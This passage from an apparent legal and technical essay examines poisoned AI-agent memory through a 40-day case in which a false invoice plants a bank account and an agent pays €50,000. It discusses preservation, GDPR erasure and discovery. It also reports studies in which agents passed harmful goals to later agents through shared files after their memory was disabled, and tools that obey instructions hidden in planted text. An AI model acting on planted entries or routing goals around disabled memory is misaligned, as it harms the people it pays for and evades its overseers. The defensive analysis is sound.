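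Good records can also make an agent safer. *MemAudit* (2026) describes software that looks for planted entries after an agent has done something harmful. The software needs a log of what the agent retrieved. Records of how entries were derived also help. In a study described by Lin and colleagues, agents learned new skills from skills they already had. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them restored more, though not all of it.

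The separation is technically simple. When Chen and colleagues tested attacks on agent memory, they made independent copies of each poisoned store, ran the attack on one and asked an agent to clean the other. Cleaning one copy did not affect the other. But they did not test whether an investigator could later use the uncleaned copy to explain a decision, so the case for separation still rests mainly on argument.

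### Forty days at the purchasing company

In earlier examples, the agent saved the false bank details and paid on the same day. Suppose instead that the events span 40 days, and that the agent's software deletes each entry after 30 days unless an employee has confirmed it.

#### Day 1: the agent saves the false details

An invoice arrives with a false account number ending in 902, and the agent saves it over the supplier's real one. Nobody suspects anything, so the company depends on what its software does automatically. Ideally, the software would hold the change until an employee had phoned the supplier. The *memorywire* format allows this by hiding a proposed entry from the agent until a reviewer approves or rejects it, and the audit log records the decision. Holding the change for that check would have prevented payment to the false account and left evidence of the attempt.

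If the company has no such check, its software should at least keep a copy of the invoice, the old account number and a log entry linking the change to the invoice. Nothing needs deleting at this point. If the software overwrites the true number without saving it, the company will have to recover it from old invoices and may be unable to show when the change happened.

#### Day 20: the agent pays

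The agent retrieves the false number and pays €50,000 into the wrong account. It then saves a note that it paid the supplier. The company's software should automatically copy the text of the retrieved entry, the retrieval log, the prompt and the payment order to storage that the agent can't change. There is no reason yet to quarantine or delete anything, because nobody has discovered the fraud.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes audit evidence from ordinary logs, which programmers write mainly to find faults and which may be incomplete. This matters here because the false entry will expire on day 31, and a log that recorded only the entry's number would then no longer show its content.

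#### Day 25: the company finds the fraud

The supplier asks why it hasn't received its money, and an employee notices the false number. The company should immediately ask its bank to try to recover the payment, and stop the agent from paying anyone else. It should then:

1. Pause the automatic merging and deletion of memory entries.
2. Copy the whole store, with its old versions and logs, to a place the agent can't read.
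3. Quarantine the false entry and everything derived from it, including the note about the successful payment.
4. Confirm the true account number by phone and save it as a new version.
5. Inspect the store before letting the agent make payments again.

Copying the agent's memory comes before cleaning it because a purge may be irreversible. If copying will take hours, the company can disconnect the agent from its memory in the meantime. Quarantining suspect entries is safer than deleting them at this stage because searches for planted content are sometimes wrong. *MemAudit* warns that its own method may remove useful memories.

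Step 5 requires more evidence than the agent's statement that it has cleaned its memory. Chen and colleagues compared the store's contents before and after cleaning, and gave agents no credit for saying they had succeeded.

If the company purges the entry before copying it, it may lose the exact wording. If it copies the entry but forgets to remove it from live memory, the next payment may go to the same thief.

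#### Day 30: Ms Rossi asks for erasure

The company should delete the notes about Ms Rossi from live memory. In the preserved copy, it should delete her phone preferences but keep the false claim that she confirmed the bank details, marked as disputed.

To keep that note, the company needs a reason that the GDPR accepts. The obvious one is the exception for legal claims. But if the company writes to Ms Rossi on day 35 that it is keeping a note for legal claims, the supplier's lawyers can cite that letter in the United States as evidence that the company already expected a lawsuit. If the company doesn't expect one, it could say that it still needs the note to investigate the fraud, but it would need compelling grounds if she objects.

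Refusing her whole request could lead to a complaint and a fine. Deleting everything that names her could destroy the best explanation of the payment. The company should sort the entries before it replies instead of making one decision for the whole copy.

#### Day 40: the supplier threatens to sue

A letter from the supplier's US lawyer makes the lawsuit clearly foreseeable. The company should issue a legal hold that covers the copy from day 25, the logs, any relevant backups and the old versions that its vendor still has. It should also copy the live memory again, because the agent may have saved relevant notes since day 25. The company should leave the quarantined entries in place until it has checked that the preserved copies are complete.

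The agent can keep working with its corrected memory. The original false entry would have expired on day 31, so a company that made its first copy on day 40 would have missed it.

### What if the lawsuit was foreseeable on day 25?

A US court could find that the company's duty to preserve evidence began before the lawyer's letter. On day 25 the company knew that it had sent the supplier's money to a stranger and that the supplier was still waiting to be paid. The two companies might well disagree about who should bear the €50,000 loss.

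The company could answer that the supplier had only asked about a late payment, and that most late payments don't lead to lawsuits. That would be a good argument before the company found the fraud, but the supplier has the better argument after that. The company may also have considered suing someone itself, such as its bank, and its internal emails could show that it expected litigation before anyone threatened to sue.

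Suppose the company's security team purged the false entry on day 26 without copying it. The company could face sanctions under Rule 37(e) if its duty to preserve evidence began on day 25, but not if it began on day 40. A court would probably treat a sincere attempt to protect the agent as carelessness rather than an attempt to hide evidence, so it could impose only the milder sanctions. The company would find it harder to argue that the purge was merely careless if the same team had carefully saved the entries that helped its case.

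If the company had copied the store on day 25, it wouldn't have to guess which date a judge would choose. The copy costs very little compared with the disputed payment, so a company should make one whenever it finds planted content that has affected money or someone's rights, even if nobody has mentioned a lawsuit.

### Can a company purge memory under a legal hold?

A legal hold doesn't require the agent to keep using the information it covers, so the purchasing company can delete the false entry from live memory once it has a complete preserved copy. Before deleting the entry, the company should open the copy and check that it contains the entry's text, earlier versions, source and retrieval history.

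Disabling memory can also destroy evidence, although it sounds like the least harmful of RAND's three options. Disabling Copilot's memory, for example, deletes the details Copilot has inferred from chats.

If a company can't export memory from a vendor's system before an urgent clean-up, it should cut off the agent's access to that memory, ask the vendor to preserve the store, and record what it did and why. Deleting the planted entry immediately is rarely necessary, because it can't influence an agent that can't read it.

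The security team also needs to know about the hold, because it may already have scheduled a routine purge.

### The defences and the four duties

The table shows how the usual defences against planted content affect four duties: to keep evidence, produce it, erase personal data and explain decisions. L marks a judgement based on law, E one based on an experiment, and A one based only on argument. There are few Es because the experiments mostly measured whether planted or deleted content survived, not whether anyone could explain a decision afterwards.

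| Defence | Keep | Produce | Erase | Explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking entries before saving | Refused entries need their own log (A) | An opponent can demand relevant refusal logs (L) | There is less personal data to erase (A) | An unlogged refusal hides the attempt (A) |
| Labelling sources | Entries stay in place (A) | An opponent can demand relevant labels (L) | Records of sources help find derived copies (E) | Labels show where an entry came from (A) |
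| Expiry dates | A required record may expire too soon (L) | The company still has to produce relevant copies that survive (L) | Derived copies may outlast the original (E) | Evidence may expire before anyone finds the fraud (A) |
| Separate stores | Each store needs its own history (A) | The company can more easily limit what it hands over (A) | The company has to search every store (A) | Investigators have less to search (A) |
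| Quarantine | The text survives (A) | The company still controls the entry (L) | The entry may still be personal data (L) | Investigators can read the suspect text (A) |
| Rollback | Overwriting may destroy evidence (L) | An opponent can demand relevant old versions (L) | The company must apply past erasures again (L) | A new version shows when the correction happened (A) |
| Purging without a copy | It can breach a legal hold (L) | The company may have to account for the gap (L) | Derived copies may survive (E) | The agent's information may be lost (A) |
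| Purging after making a preserved copy | It can satisfy a hold if the copy is complete (L) | An opponent can demand the relevant parts (L) | Erasure requests still cover the copy (L) | The copy shows what the agent had if it includes versions and reads (A) |

### Conflicts that remain

#### The preserved copy has legal risks of its own

Lin and colleagues specify that preserved logs and snapshots remain subject to erasure and access rules. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for storing too much information about erasure requests in its logs. The paper advises companies to keep deleted data out of logs, record only what is essential and set a date for deleting old logs.

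Destroying a key can help, but only if the company destroys the right one. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), software calculates each log entry's key from a master key that covers a longer period. Deleting an entry's key achieves nothing while the master key remains, because the software can calculate the same key from it again. The paper presents this as a technical method and does not claim that it satisfies the GDPR.

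The supplier can also demand relevant parts of the copy in discovery. Suppose the agent noted in January that "this supplier rarely chases late payments". The company could have let that note expire under its normal schedule, but if the copy still contains it when the lawsuit becomes foreseeable, the company may have to hand it over. This is a reason to choose short retention periods in advance, but not to delete embarrassing notes once a dispute has begun.

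#### A blocked attack may leave no evidence

If a filter refuses the false bank details on day 1 without logging the refusal, the thief could try again with another supplier's name before anyone notices. The log should give the time, source and reason for each refusal. If the company has archived the original email, it doesn't need a second copy of the text. But a web page may change or disappear, so the company may need to quarantine the refused text for a while.

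Early expiry causes a similar problem. In the example, the company found the fraud 24 days after the agent saved the false entry. If entries had expired after a week and the archive had kept them for only one more week, the false entry would already have been deleted. Keeping expired entries for a year would help expose frauds that take longer to discover, but it would also retain more personal data. A company can reduce this conflict by keeping entries about payments longer than notes about people's preferences, but it can't remove it completely because one note may contain both.

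#### Search tools may read the planted text again

A lawyer might use an AI tool to search the preserved copy for the supplier's bank details. The tool could report the false number as fact, save it to its own memory if it has one, or follow instructions hidden in the planted text. This is an inference from experiments in which agents read emails and web pages, but the preserved copy contains the same kind of text. The supplier's lawyers could have the same problem if they search the copy with an AI tool.

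The company should use a search tool that has no lasting memory and can't send messages or make payments. It should also label the quarantined entries and have a person read the originals. A protective order may restrict searches with such a tool, because the Kansas court in *Airbnb v. Tillman* treated an agent's access to local files as submission to an AI tool. Robinson reports that an interim order in October, before the final ruling, had stopped both sides from giving AI platforms access to the other's confidential information.

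The company also has to keep the preserved copy out of the purchasing agent's reach. Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory. Some agents passed those goals to later agents through shared files. If the company puts the copy in a folder that the purchasing agent can open, the agent may again use the false account number in a payment.

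#### Rollback removes honest entries too

Restoring the agent's whole memory to the day before the false invoice would remove 25 days of legitimate entries. The company could copy them back but would need to check whether each one depended on the false number.

Ding and colleagues also warn that after a rollback, an agent may write a slightly different version of a request it has already sent, so a payment system may treat it as new and pay twice. The company should keep a list of completed payments outside the agent's memory and check it before every payment. Ding and colleagues found no work in their survey that reported the success rate or cost of recovery after memory had become corrupted.

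#### A larger archive gives a thief more to steal

The preserved copy contains suppliers' true account numbers, the names of their staff and perhaps the company's rules for approving payments, all of which would help someone write a more convincing false invoice. Much of this may have been saved without anyone choosing to save it. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries in which the system had created 96% without the user's authorisation.

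Encryption reduces this risk. In the system built by Ameur and colleagues, the encrypted memories can stay in ordinary databases and backups, and the secret needed to read them is small enough to keep in a hardware security module, a device that protects keys. But lawyers and auditors must be able to read the preserved copy, and a thief who takes over one of their accounts may be able to read it too.

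Measures that protect evidence from tampering can increase the risk of theft. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that an intruder who controls a computer can delete the end of its log, and that detecting this requires copies on another machine. Each extra copy must also be protected from theft. The purchasing company should therefore keep complete records of payments, keep much less about the agent's routine work, and set a deletion date for both that only a legal hold or another legal duty can extend.
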